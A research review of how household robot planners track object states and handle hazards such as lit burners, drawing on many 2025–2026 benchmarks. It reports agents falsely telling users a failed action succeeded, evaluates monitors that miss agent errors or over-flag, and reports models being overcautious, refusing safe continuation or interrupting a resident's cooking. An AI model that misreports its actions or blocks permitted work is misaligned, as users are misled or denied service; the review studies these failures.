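Hui and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones and found that acting on an outdated state was one of the main failures. In one run, the agent kept trying a route after it had become blocked. Other agents detected that something was wrong but misidentified the cause, or changed their plan without checking whether the change had worked. The low scores therefore reflect poor replanning as well as outdated state information.

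Reasoning substantially improved the scores of three of the four models that the researchers tested with and without it. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on successful runs, which raised its score from 10.57% to 23.10%. When they edited those runs so that the agent diagnosed changes, refreshed its view of the state and checked its results, the trained model scored only slightly higher, at 25.11%, but needed less than half as many tool calls.

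### When looking again helps

Looking again can correct a stale belief, but only if the robot can observe the thing in question.

| Question | What a camera can tell the robot |
|---|---|
| Is the fridge door open? | Usually the answer, if the robot is in the kitchen |
| Is the gas burner lit? | Often the answer, though a pot may hide a low flame |
| Is the pot hot? | Very little, unless there is steam or the camera detects heat |
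| Is there water in the closed kettle? | Nothing until someone opens it, unless it has a window |
| Is the burner on in another room? | Nothing until the robot goes there |
| Has somebody already added salt to the sauce? | Probably nothing |

To know how hot the pot is, the robot needs a suitable sensor or an estimate based on when the burner was turned off and how quickly the pot cools. It also needs a record of whether salt was added, because looking at the sauce later won't show it.

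Older models also had trouble following a series of changes from images. In the shell game, GPT-4o identified every swap correctly when it saw one picture at a time. But after ten pictures it found the ball only 35.8% of the time, even when it reasoned step by step. When it translated each picture into text first and worked from the text, it found the ball 99.4% of the time. So the main problem was carrying the state from one image to the next. A robot using such a model could record each observation in words as it arrives.

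The best newer models have nearly closed this gap on short sequences. After ten swaps shown in pictures, Claude 4.5 Opus found the ball every time and GPT-5.2 did so 99.0% of the time. After ten chess moves, also shown in pictures, both got more than 99% of the squares right. The pictures were clean drawings and the prompt explained how to read them, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the models would track objects in a cluttered kitchen.

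Models vary widely in how well they check an old record against an image. Sun and Zhang found that Qwen3.6-Plus spotted outdated map entries about as well from a picture of the grid as from text. GLM-5.1 did well with text, but its F1 score fell by 0.83 with pictures, to 0.067 out of 1. In *Theory of Space* (2026), agents explored a space again after some objects had moved. Their beliefs stayed biased towards the old arrangement, markedly more so when they relied on vision, especially about which way objects faced.

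A robot can't inspect the whole home before every action, so it has to choose what to check. Records of when and how it last confirmed each object's state can help it choose. If it lit a burner an hour ago and somebody has been in the kitchen since, checking the burner is more useful than rechecking the pan it has just put down.

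## When a tracking error becomes a missed hazard

Supper is on the table, the right burner is still lit, and the robot is about to leave the kitchen. To prevent a fire, its planner has to complete a chain of four steps:

1. Hold the right state: the right burner is on.
2. Recognise the danger: nobody will be there to watch the flame.
3. Choose a mitigation, meaning an action that removes the hazard, such as turning the right burner off.
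4. Carry it out, on the correct knob.

A failure at any step leaves the burner lit, so the outcome alone doesn't show which step failed.

Models often identify a risk correctly but fail to handle it properly. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed models computer-generated images of robots at work and scored three things in order: the type of response the model chose, whether it identified the risk, and whether it handled the risk properly. GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong type of response in 29.6% of the image sequences where it should have continued with precautions. When it chose correctly, it misidentified the risk in only 6.1% of cases. When it got both right, its next action or its precautions were still inadequate in 27.1% of cases.

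### Danger that depends on the state

Putting a knife on a table is usually safe, but not when a child is standing next to it. Zhang, Qu and colleagues, whose study of planners found many workable but dangerous plans, express this with a danger counter d. It starts at zero, and each action a(t) can change it:

d(t+1) = d(t) + δ, if a(t) is a dangerous action and its condition c holds in the state s(t)

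d(t+1) = d(t), otherwise

For the knife, c is "a child is near the table" and δ is the amount of danger the action adds. A plan is safe if it reaches its goal and d ends no higher than a chosen limit, which was zero in the tests. A negative δ can represent an action that reduces danger, such as cleaning up a spill.

In the supper example, the dangerous action is leaving the kitchen, and its condition is that a burner is on. If the robot turns the right burner off first, the condition is false when it leaves, and d stays at zero.

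The planner can check the condition c only against its belief about the kitchen. It therefore misses a danger when a tracking error makes c false in that belief while c is true in the kitchen.

The counter changes only when the robot acts, so d stays the same if the robot waits in the hall while a pan overheats. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead defines the hazard as three conditions that must never hold together: the stove is on, the robot is out of the kitchen, and at least time T has passed. A planner then has to track how long the stove has been unattended as well as whether it is on.

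### What 23 models did

Zhang and colleagues built 12,279 tasks from household planning tests, injury records and a database of social norms. Each model received the starting state, the goal and the ordinary effects of every action. The description included facts such as a child being near the table, but left out the rule that made an action dangerous. The tasks therefore depended more on recognising danger than on finding out or remembering where the child was.

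A program checked every plan. These are the results for the five best planners on 1,044 of the harder tasks:

| Model | Plans that reach the goal | Share of those that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

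A plan works only if each action is possible in the state left by the earlier actions. For example, a robot can't put a knife in a closed drawer. Models that reach the goal 99% of the time must therefore be tracking most of the changes their plans depend on, so their dangerous plans probably come mainly from failures at stages after state tracking. This isn't certain, because a plan can succeed even if the model doesn't track the fact that makes it dangerous.

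The effect of plan length also suggests that models did not often plan dangerously because they had lost track of the state. If they had, longer plans should have made danger much harder to avoid. Tasks that every model failed to plan had plans 0.99 standard deviations longer than tasks that every model planned successfully, but when Zhang and colleagues ranked the tasks by how hard it was to avoid danger, the difference was only 0.21. A typical task took only about five actions and none took more than about 25, so the result is weak evidence about longer procedures, such as an evening of cooking.

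The number of extra actions needed for safety mattered more. When the researchers added up to 64 irrelevant options to a task, GPT-5-mini still nearly always reached its goal, but its rate of avoiding danger fell by 24.4 percentage points.

### Which tracking errors matter

The same kind of mistake can have very different consequences, depending on what it is about and in which direction it goes.

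| What the planner believes | What is true | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The right burner is off | It is on | Hides a hazard |
| The right burner is on | It is off | Costs a needless check |
| The sauce jar is on the left shelf | It is on the right shelf | None for safety |
| Nothing about the tap | It is running | No safety rule about the tap can take effect |

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety. Suppose one tracker is wrong about burners 10% of the time, always by recording an unlit burner as on, and another is wrong 3% of the time, always by recording a lit burner as off. The second tracker is more accurate, but only it misses hazards. In the supper table, one wrong value out of 77 is enough to leave the burner lit.

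A needless intervention can do more harm than a needless check. *HomeLoop* (2026) includes a fire and an ordinary cooking session in a simulated home. Both begin with the same alarm, and at first only a camera image would distinguish them. OpenAI's Astra switched off the stove in both within 0.6 seconds of simulated time, before taking an image. That was the right action in the fire, but it interrupted the resident's cooking in the other case.

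Leading models seem more prone to excessive caution than to carelessness. In Cui and colleagues' image sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 simply went ahead in 3.4% of the cases that called for a precaution, a question, a refusal or human help, but failed to go ahead in 42.1% of the cases where continuing was safe. These are errors in choosing a response, which a model can make even when its belief about the state is correct.

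An attribute can also become relevant later. Whether a metal knife is on a plate or beside it usually doesn't matter until the robot puts the plate in the microwave. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) includes this hazard in its tests of household planners. A tracker that drops every detail irrelevant to the current step would lose the knife's location before it mattered.

Missing entries are harder to correct than wrong ones because the record contains nothing to check. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. If the robot records where the lamp and pitcher are but not how the cord connects them, it can keep its arm well clear of the pitcher and still drag the pitcher off the table when it moves the lamp.

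### When the agent misjudges its own actions

Some of the most dangerous wrong beliefs are about whether the agent's own last action worked. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in records of software agents doing tasks such as banking and booking travel. It included only failures that could have serious or irreversible consequences. Three of its twelve error types concern the state of the task. The kitchen examples in this table are analogies, since the study didn't cover robots.

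| Type of error | Office example | Kitchen equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of progress | A recurring rent payment already exists, and the agent creates another | The robot has switched the hob off with its single power button, then presses it again |
| Continuing after an error | A payment times out, and the agent arranges the shipment anyway | The gripper slips on the knob, and the robot leaves |
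| False report of success | An email fails to send, and the agent tells the user that it went out | The burner is lit, and the robot tells its owner that it is off |

These errors can lead to further mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that treats a failed command as successful and then issues further commands that depend on it. A robot that wrongly records a burner as off might likewise put a plastic bowl on it.

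The benchmark has 596 records with an average of 24 steps. Of these records, 430 contain at least one risky step, for a total of 978 risky steps. The researchers planted most of the errors, so these counts don't measure how often agents make them. The records test how well another model can find them.

Of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at telling risky records from safe ones, with an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 91.0 for people. Finding the exact error was harder. Sonnet found and correctly labelled 47.4% of the errors about the state of the task, mislabelled about 21%, and missed 31.4%. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 24.1% and missed 42.7%.

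Wang and colleagues also cut off the risky records immediately after the first risky action, to simulate a monitor watching the agent work. No general-purpose model recognised more than 45% of these shortened records as risky. Two models designed to monitor agents flagged more than 90% of them, but they also flagged 79% and 94% of the excerpts from safe records. A second model monitoring a household planner could therefore miss many errors while there is still time to correct them, or raise so many false alarms that its warnings are of little use. However, the evidence of an error might be clearer in a kitchen than in an office log.

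The state category is also broader than state tracking. An agent that reports a failed email as sent may have registered the failure and still reported it wrongly. The labels can miss tracking errors too, because each risky step gets only one label and the annotators used the state category only when no other category fitted.

Tsai and colleagues propose keeping a safety restriction active until there is evidence that the physical change happened, and that it happened to the right object. This remedy fits all three types. When the robot isn't sure that the burner is off, following the rule risks an unnecessary check instead of a missed hazard.

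### A calculation with invented numbers

A calculation with invented rates shows how much a planner could gain from better tracking. Suppose the planner encounters 1,000 hazard states and wrongly tracks 5% of them as safe. It fails to recognise 30% of the rest as dangerous, and it fails to remove 40% of those it does recognise. The last rate covers errors in both choosing a mitigation and carrying it out.

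| What happens to 1,000 hazards | 5% tracking error | Perfect tracking | 40% tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner wrongly believes the state is safe | 50 | 0 | 400 |
| It has the right state but doesn't recognise the danger | 285 | 300 | 180 |
| It recognises the danger but doesn't remove it | 266 | 280 | 168 |
| It removes the hazard | 399 | 420 | 252 |
| **Share missed** | **60%** | **58%** | **75%** |

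With perfect tracking, the planner has the right state for 50 more hazards, but it removes only 21 of them. It fails on the other 29 at a later step. Perfect recognition would lower the share of hazards missed from 60% to 43%, and perfect mitigation would lower it to 34%.

If e, r and m are the error rates for tracking, recognition and mitigation, then

share missed = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − r)(1 − m)

With the invented values for r and m, each percentage point of tracking error adds 0.42 points to the share of hazards missed. If recognition and mitigation were perfect, each point of tracking error would add a full point. Tracking therefore matters more as planners get better at recognition and mitigation. If all three error rates were 5%, the planner would miss 14% of hazards. Perfect tracking would lower that to just under 10%, removing almost a third of the misses.

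Tracking error could reach 40% over a long procedure because mistakes can build up, especially when a planner has no room to reason. At that level, tracking errors would be a major cause of missed hazards, even if the weaknesses at later stages stayed the same.

The calculation makes several assumptions that may not hold:

- **The later rates stay the same when tracking improves.** Hazards that a better tracker uncovers could be unusually easy to recognise, as a forgotten burner might be. Perfect tracking would then help more than the table shows.
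- **A planner never removes a hazard it doesn't know about.** A robot that turns every burner off before leaving the kitchen would do so routinely.
- **Each hazard gets one chance.** A robot that returns to the kitchen may notice the flame.
- **All hazards count equally, and false alarms cost nothing.** A lit burner is worse than a dirty plate, and people may switch off a robot that keeps interrupting their cooking.

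The poor rates for recognition and mitigation are plausible. Farag and colleagues gave nine language models exact descriptions of simulated kitchens and asked each to write a complete household plan, check it for hazards and revise it. The models still had to track the changes their own plans would make, and on average they left 57% of the hazards they encountered unmitigated. The similarity to the 58% in the table is a coincidence.

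Cui and colleagues provide a rough comparison of models that track task progress about equally well. They asked models how far a robot's task had progressed, and separately scored their complete safety decisions, which meant getting the response, the risk and the handling all right.

| Model | Progress judged correctly | Complete decision correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 60.4% | 26.9% |
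| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 22.6% | 7.8% |

GPT-6 Astra and Qwen judged progress about equally well, but Astra made more than twice as many correct decisions. MiMo, which was much worse at judging progress, also made the fewest correct decisions. These results are consistent with tracking being necessary but far from sufficient for correct decisions. But judging progress through a task is not the same as tracking the state of a burner, and the models differ in many other ways.

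### A hot pot, an open fridge and two burners

Better tracking should reduce the number of hazards a model misses because it has an object's state wrong. Three cases from the supper show where better tracking would help and where it wouldn't.

**The pot is still hot after its burner goes off.** A planner can track the left burner perfectly and still let a child pick up the pot. Knowing that the burner is off may even make things worse, if the planner treats "off" as meaning that everything on the burner is safe. Better tracking helps here only if it covers the pot's temperature separately. Treating a cool pot as hot is the safer error, since it leads only to a wait or the use of oven gloves.

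The planner still has to recognise when heat is dangerous. A hot pot at the back of the stove may need no action, but passing it to a child is dangerous. In the notation above, "the pot is hot" is part of the condition c for handing it over.

Current models can usually keep track of changes that the text states outright, even over sequences much longer than thirty steps. Yet *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model tends to concentrate on the current step and can lose track of other changes it has caused, such as leaving a refrigerator open. That behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model tracked the refrigerator's state incorrectly or just didn't consider it.

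The tests by Farag and colleagues leave the same question open. They check the kitchen for hazards at the end of a plan, including open fridges and lit burners. When asked about single actions, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe ones. But with its safest prompt, only 78.2% of its plans were both successful and safe, and hazards left at the end accounted for 62% of its unsafe tasks. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) also found that models recognise hazards better than they deal with them. A model that leaves the fridge open might have lost track of the door, or might have stopped planning once it reached the goal.

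In this case, the robot may need only a list of actions it still has to complete, rather than a full record of the kitchen. *RoboSafe* (2025) uses rules that link a risky action to one that must follow it within a set number of steps, such as turning a stove on and then off. A similar rule could add closing the fridge to the list whenever the robot opens it. The robot would have to keep the list through all thirty steps, and the list wouldn't include closing a door that somebody else opened.

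How long an object has been in a state also matters. A fridge door can safely stay open for ten seconds while the robot takes out the sauce, but not for an hour. The entry "fridge: open" is accurate in both cases, so a planner also needs the time the door opened to distinguish them.

Suppose the planner confuses the two burners, recording the left one as on and the right one as off when the opposite is true. It identifies a lit burner as a hazard and turns the left knob to "off". The right burner stays lit, but the planner now records both as off, so it has no reason to check again.

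A tracking error caused this failure, and better tracking would have removed the hazard. The planner recognised the danger and chose a suitable type of action, so scoring only those steps would reveal no error. Scoring only the outcome might lead an evaluator to blame poor mitigation. Counting the hazard as recognised but not removed would also put this case in the wrong row of the invented calculation, which would then understate how much tracking matters.

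A robot can guard against this mistake without tracking perfectly. It could look for a flame after turning the knob, or turn both burners off once the cooking is finished. Turning both off halfway through would also work, but the sauce would be left unfinished.

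## What household safety tests show about the cause

A planner may leave a burner lit because it confused that burner with another or because it ignored the flame. Researchers can distinguish such causes by giving the planner some of the information it needs, such as the current state of the kitchen or the relevant safety rule, and checking which hazards it still misses. Several household tests published since 2025 allow such comparisons.

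### Before the risky step and after it

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks, built in a physics simulator. The planner chooses one action at a time from 18 skills, such as opening a container or turning on an appliance. Before each choice, it receives the instruction, images of the room from several angles, and lists of objects and its previous actions. The reference plans take 2 to 15 steps.

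The benchmark checks two kinds of safety condition. A pre-caution must hold before a risky action. For example, there should be no oil bottle on the stove when the robot lights a burner. A post-caution is a condition the robot must restore afterward, for example by turning the burner off after cooking or closing the fridge after taking something out. Post-cautions make up 75.8% of the risks. A condition counts only if the planner takes the action that triggers it.

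Timing matters as well as the final state. A robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate has broken a pre-caution, even though the plate is clean at the end.

The models did far better on post-cautions than on pre-cautions, which suggests that forgotten states are not the main cause of missed hazards. Forgetting should make post-cautions harder, because the planner has to come back to something it did several steps earlier. The robot making supper failed to meet two post-cautions when it left the burner lit and the fridge open. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. It met 81.5% of the triggered post-cautions and 16.7% of the triggered pre-cautions.

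| Model and safety prompt | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Pre-cautions met | Post-cautions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o, told to identify risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o, given the exact conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
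| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to identify risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the exact conditions | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100% | 89.0% |

With the general reminder, GPT-4o met 61.5% of all triggered conditions. This figure and the separate scores for pre-cautions and post-cautions imply that pre-cautions were about 31% of the triggered conditions but about two thirds of the misses. Even if forgetting a state caused every missed post-caution, that would explain only about a third of GPT-4o's misses.

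But some pre-cautions also depend on tracking. One rule requires the robot to let hot liquid cool before putting its container on a wooden or plastic surface. A camera image may not show that the liquid is hot, so the planner has to infer it from an earlier step. Lu and colleagues don't report separate scores for such rules.

Small differences in the table mean little. The task percentages for the commercial models are all multiples of 1.25, which suggests that each model ran on only 80 of the scenarios.

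### What the action history gives away

In a side experiment, an accurate description of the starting layout helped planners more with pre-cautions than with post-cautions. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because planners can handle post-cautions by reasoning from the written list of past actions, whereas pre-cautions depend more on looking at the room.

In the supper example, the list would contain "turn the right burner on" and no later entry that turns it off, so a planner could tell that the burner was still on by checking a dozen or so entries. The post-caution scores therefore suggest that planners seldom lose track of a clearly recorded change over a few steps. They are much weaker evidence about an evening of cooking, or about a planner whose software drops old actions to save space. Only the robot changes anything in this simulator, so the test also leaves out the unseen changes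 that caused trouble in WorldLines.

When the prompts stated the exact conditions, GPT-4o met 91.2% of all triggered conditions. Its score on pre-cautions rose from 16.7% to 94.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on post-cautions hardly changed. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is noticing risks without help. When they asked GPT-4o what could go wrong before it started, it named only 53.3% of the risks.

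That conclusion is reasonable, but besides pointing out a danger, a condition that mentions the stove may prompt the planner to work out whether the stove is on, as a direct question would. A planner can also meet the condition without knowing the stove's state, by adding "turn the stove off" as a routine last step. The 91.2% therefore does not measure how accurately GPT-4o tracked the states of objects in the kitchen.

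Both models still missed about 10% of post-cautions even when given the conditions. Some of these misses may be tracking errors, but the score includes unfinished tasks, so others may come from runs in which the robot got stuck before it could carry out the post-cautions.

### A kitchen with its state written down

*SafetyALFRED*, published in April 2026, removes most of the need for tracking. It tests eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families in 30 simulated kitchens with six kinds of hazard. Before each action, the model receives an image and the true history of actions, even if it would have acted differently at an earlier step. In half of the tests, it also receives a text description of the visible objects and their states. Separately, the researchers show each model the same scenes and ask whether there is a hazard.

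With the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of hazards when questioned but mitigated only 60.1% while acting. Both figures are averages over the six kinds of hazard, and the researchers tested this model on only 100 examples because of the cost.

| Hazard | Recognised, with description | Mitigated, with description | Mitigated, image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit burner | 100% | 100% | 29.4% |
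| Metal or flammable object in the microwave | 100% | 92.9% | 14.3% |
| Open fridge | 100% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Phone, book or paper towels in the sink | 85.7% | 35.7% | 7.1% |
| Object on a dirty floor | 92.9% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| Open cabinet | 76.5% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

Gemini dealt with the open fridge in 91.7% of cases and the open cabinet in 11.8%, which would be consistent with 11 of 12 fridges and 2 of 17 cabinets. Trouble tracking doors is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because a fridge and a cabinet are each either open or closed, and the model received the same kind of information about both. The model more probably treated an open cabinet as less urgent, or as no hazard at all while it was doing something else.

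Given only images, Gemini recognised every lit burner when questioned but turned off only 29.4% of them while carrying out a task. With a text description of the scene in the prompt, it turned off all of them. The researchers suggest that a model may be less able to use the many details in an image when it also has a task to carry out.

The headline figure for mitigation may be too low, and the one for hazard detection may be too high. A mitigation counted only if the model chose the expected corrective action and also gave "remove hazard" as its purpose, so a model that closed a cabinet out of routine would get no credit. Gemini reported a hazard on 87.1% of the steps where the researchers had inserted none. It had to name the right hazard to score on the hazardous scenes, but a model that warns about something on almost every step will also find more of the real hazards.

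### Seven tracking errors in 162

The researchers also read 162 faulty responses by hand and sorted them by type.

| Type of error | Count | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ignored | 55 | 34% | The model reports a phone in the sink when questioned, but turns on the tap while acting |
| Perception error | 43 | 27% | The model overlooks the hazard both when questioned and while acting |
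| Imagined or misidentified hazard | 42 | 26% | The model warns about a kettle near hot burners when the stove is off |
| Missing physical knowledge | 11 | 7% | The model mentions a spoon in the microwave and calls the scene safe |
| State tracking error | 7 | 4% | The model takes a cooled potato out of the fridge and puts it back in |
| Wrong output format | 4 | 2% | The model gives a goal where it should give an action |

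In *SafetyALFRED*, a "state tracking error" means that the model repeats a finished step or loses its place in the task. The category doesn't include forgetting that a burner is lit, so the 4% figure doesn't show how often tracking failures cause missed hazards.

The set-up also hides most tracking errors. Suppose a model opens the fridge at step 4 and at step 5 wrongly treats it as closed. At step 6 it receives the true list of actions again, so the mistake can't carry over. When the prompt includes a description, it also gives the current state of the visible objects. The researchers designed it this way to stop early mistakes from spreading through a task, and they describe the results as a best case. Seven is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate. The researchers also don't explain how they selected the 162 responses.

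Some of the 55 hazards labeled as ignored may also be less clear-cut. In the phone example, the acting model wrote that no hazards were present and turned on the tap to wash a knife. It may have noticed the phone but prioritized the knife, or it may never have considered where the phone was, because turning on a tap doesn't seem to require it. The second possibility resembles the planner that never works out whether the right burner is on. The written responses aren't enough to tell which happened.

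With almost nothing to track, Gemini dealt with only 60.1% of the hazards. If its success rates at the later steps from state to mitigation stayed the same, a 5% tracking error would raise its failure rate only from about 40% to about 43%.

### Not seeing the hazard

Poor perception explains a good part of the failures in both benchmarks. Without text descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hazard recognition in *SafetyALFRED* fell from 92.5% to 52.5%, and its mitigation fell from 60.1% to 33.1%. With boxes drawn around the visible objects in *IS-Bench*, the same model named 65.7% of the risks before planning, up from 47.8%. Captions that the models wrote for themselves didn't help and made some models worse, perhaps because the captions left out the details that made a scene dangerous.

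Perception and tracking aren't fully separate causes of error. If a planner fails to detect a phone in the sink, its record of the sink will be wrong at every later step. An evaluator who looks only at the last step might call this a tracking failure, even though the planner never had the correct state.

### Seeing it but not judging it dangerous

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests risk recognition on its own. Each of its 329 test cases pairs a real photograph with an action a robot might take, and the model has to judge whether the action is risky. If the photograph shows a plant with a power strip underneath, watering the plant is risky, but moving the power strip away first is not. Nothing in the task depends on earlier steps, so tracking can't cause an error.

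Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, judging 58.4% of cases correctly, and GPT-5.1 got 55.8%. About half of the cases are risky, so these scores are not far above guessing. On a smaller balanced sample, people were right 85.6% of the time and GPT-5.1 55.5%.

Many of the errors were false alarms. Gemini called 83.3% of the safe cases risky. The low accuracy therefore shows that the models' warnings do little to separate a dangerous action from a safe one in the same room, not that the models overlook most dangers when asked about them. A planner that acted on every warning would hardly get anything done. The models were also biased towards dangers that are easy to see, such as fire and sharp objects. They more often missed contamination and chemical exposure, which can depend on what has touched what.

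Accurate recognition also seems to matter for the next stage. Choi and colleagues took risky steps from *IS-Bench* and gave three planners, including GPT-4o, warnings written by other models.

| What the warning got right | Planner chose the right mitigation |
|---|---|
| The type of risk and the hazard | 90.4% |
| The hazard only | 78.5% |
| The type of risk only | 58.6% |
| Neither | 28.4% |

Part of this gap may come from confusing scenes, which are likely to cause both a wrong warning and a wrong action. Correcting the warning might therefore help less than the table suggests.

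The warning model uses only the current image, and Choi and colleagues point out that it would miss a lit stove outside the camera's view. A robot standing in the doorway with its back to the burner would need a record of having lit it to recognise the danger. A failure to track the burner's state would therefore show up as a failure to recognise the danger.

### Finishing the task first

Models also tend to continue a task when they should stop and remove a hazard. In *SafetyALFRED*, Qwen 3 VL 32B, given descriptions, chose the right action 80.7% of the time when it had to handle an object and there was no hazard. It mitigated only 19.7% of hazards, so a general inability to plan doesn't explain the failures.

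The wrong actions mostly served the goal. When there was metal or something flammable in the microwave, 55% of the wrong actions were closing the microwave or turning it on. When there was a phone or book in the sink, 39% were turning on the tap.

Lit burners were an exception. About half of the wrong actions for them picked up an unrelated object, and 22% turned off an unrelated one. A planner that turns off the wrong object has probably identified the right action, so this error is similar to confusing the left and right burners. The paper doesn't report how often the unrelated object was another burner.

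To reduce the conflict between safety and the task, the researchers had one copy of a model look only for hazards and pass its findings to a second copy, which acted. Qwen 3 VL 32B then mitigated 71.1% of microwave hazards, up from 0.7%. Its overall mitigation rate rose much less, from 19.7% to 32.5%, and its rate for lit burners fell from 71.2% to 43.7%.

Asking one model to do both jobs more carefully can also make it complete fewer tasks. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to identify risks before acting, it met many more pre-cautions but completed far fewer tasks, so its share of safely completed tasks stayed at 33.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only slightly fewer tasks, and its share of safely completed tasks rose by ten points, which suggests that stronger planners can be more cautious in this way without completing far fewer tasks.

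### Knowing the danger and still failing

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) followed individual runs from the planner's hazard prediction to the outcome. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three open models on 23 simulated robot-arm tasks, running each model 100 times on each task. In the standard set-up, the prompts included general safety rules, such as moving electronic devices before pouring water.

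In one task, the robot has to cut fruit near a person's hand and can request human help. GPT-4o mini predicted a hazard to the person in all 100 runs, but it cut the fruit each time without requesting help, and every run ended unsafely. GPT-4o also predicted the hazard every time, but it requested help in 88 runs and finished safely in 80.

In another test, the robot has to water a plant that stands near a power strip. In one version, GPT-4o mini correctly predicted an electrical hazard in all 100 runs. In 52 of them, its first plan had the robot put the power strip somewhere else without first picking it up. The robot went on to water the plant in 32 of those 52 runs, and all 52 ended unsafe.

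This may be a small tracking error. A robot must be holding the strip to place it, so the planner may have tracked the gripper's contents incorrectly. It may also have tracked correctly that the gripper was empty but left out a step. Zhang and colleagues record a missing prerequisite, which fits either explanation.

GPT-4o mini became less safe in the watering task when the watering can was easier to grasp. In the standard set-up, where the can was awkward to grasp, it completed the task in 64% of runs and did so safely in 36%. With the easier grasp, it completed the task in every run but never safely. The power strip was present in both versions and the model had no more to track in the easier one, so a heavier tracking load can't explain the change. GPT-4o improved on both measures with the easier grasp, so the effect isn't general.

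### Hazards left at the end

The best reason not to dismiss forgotten states as a cause comes from *SafeBranch*, by Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026). To collect data for training a safer planner, they ran Qwen3-VL-32B repeatedly on the *IS-Bench* tasks and recorded 853 safety violations. In 585 of these, the planner had finished the task but left a hazard behind, such as a running tap or an open cabinet.

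The raw number of leftover hazards doesn't show that the planner was worse at conditions that apply at the end, so it need not contradict the finding that planners handle post-cautions well. The 585 violations are 69% of the total, but by Lee and colleagues' count, these conditions make up 244 of the 321 in the tasks, or 76%. The comparison is rough because a single run can produce several violations.

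The violations yielded 743 candidate training examples, each built around one unsafe decision. In 390 of them (52%), the action was unsafe because of an earlier action or state, so a planner that considered only the present moment could not have known it was unsafe. The planner did have a list of its past actions, so this count doesn't show how often the planner had lost track of what had happened.

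Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when somebody reminds the planner. In 147 tasks with an extra object in the scene, GPT-4o checked the untrained planner's actions and, if a hazard remained at the end, told it what to fix. They examined 46 runs that were still unsafe:

- In 34 runs, GPT-4o named the missing step and the planner left it out again. In one, the planner stored a cleaning product in a cabinet, GPT-4o told it to close the cabinet before finishing, and the new plan still didn't close it.
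- In six runs, the robot got stuck, so the final check never took place.
- In five runs, the suggested repair needed a preparatory step that the planner didn't take, and the software then carried out the original unsafe action.

Forgetting the object's state can't explain why the 34 runs stayed unsafe, because the reminder gave the model both the state and the remedy. This count leaves out any runs that became safe, so it doesn't show how often reminders fail. The weakness may also be specific to the smaller model, since GPT-4o met 90% of post-cautions when its prompt stated them.

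To train the planner, Lee and colleagues returned the simulator to the moment of the unsafe decision and had the planner choose again with a hint. They then removed the hint and trained the planner to prefer the safe choice over the unsafe one. In one task, a planner trained only to imitate safe actions wiped a dirty plate before putting a peach on it, but then kept placing the peach and never finished. The planner trained on paired choices wiped the plate, placed the peach and closed the fridge.

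The trained planner safely completed nine of 32 test tasks, up from one before training. The researchers used the same 32 tasks to choose the best version of the planner, so this result is somewhat inflated. On 138 tasks with unfamiliar objects, safe completion rose from 4.8% to 46.9%. In *SafetyALFRED*, the share of hazards the planner handled correctly rose from 27.4% to 43.8%.

The trained planner received no extra information about the state of the home, so it must have made better use of what it already had. That counts against missing information as the main problem. Poor state tracking could still be the main problem, because training may have taught the planner to work out states that it used to ignore. Extra training had a similar effect on the models that Li, Cao and Cheung probed. The typical failure was still a hazard left in place at the end, which happened in nine of the ten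 test tasks that the trained planner completed unsafely.

### Longer plans and newer models

None of these five studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest commercial model among them is GPT-5.1, which only Choi and colleagues used, and only to judge risks. The image tests by Cui and colleagues did include GPT-6 Astra, and they suggest that the main weakness may have shifted from recognising risks to handling them.

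None of the five measures tracking errors and missed hazards in the same runs while making the plan longer. Lee and colleagues count an average of only 5.8 steps in the reference plans in *IS-Bench*. *SafetyALFRED* supplies the correct history before every action, and the photographs in *EMBGUARD* have no history. The evidence that perception, recognition and priority are the main causes therefore comes from short tasks, mostly with a written list of past actions. A planner is least likely to lose track of whether a burner is on under those conditions.

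Researchers could adapt the post-cautions in *IS-Bench* to fill this gap. They would keep the task the same but insert 0, 20 or 80 harmless steps between lighting the burner and finishing. The planner would see the full action list in half the runs and only the latest actions in the other half. Just before the robot left the kitchen, the researchers would copy the planner and ask the copy whether the burner was on, so that the question couldn't influence the original run.

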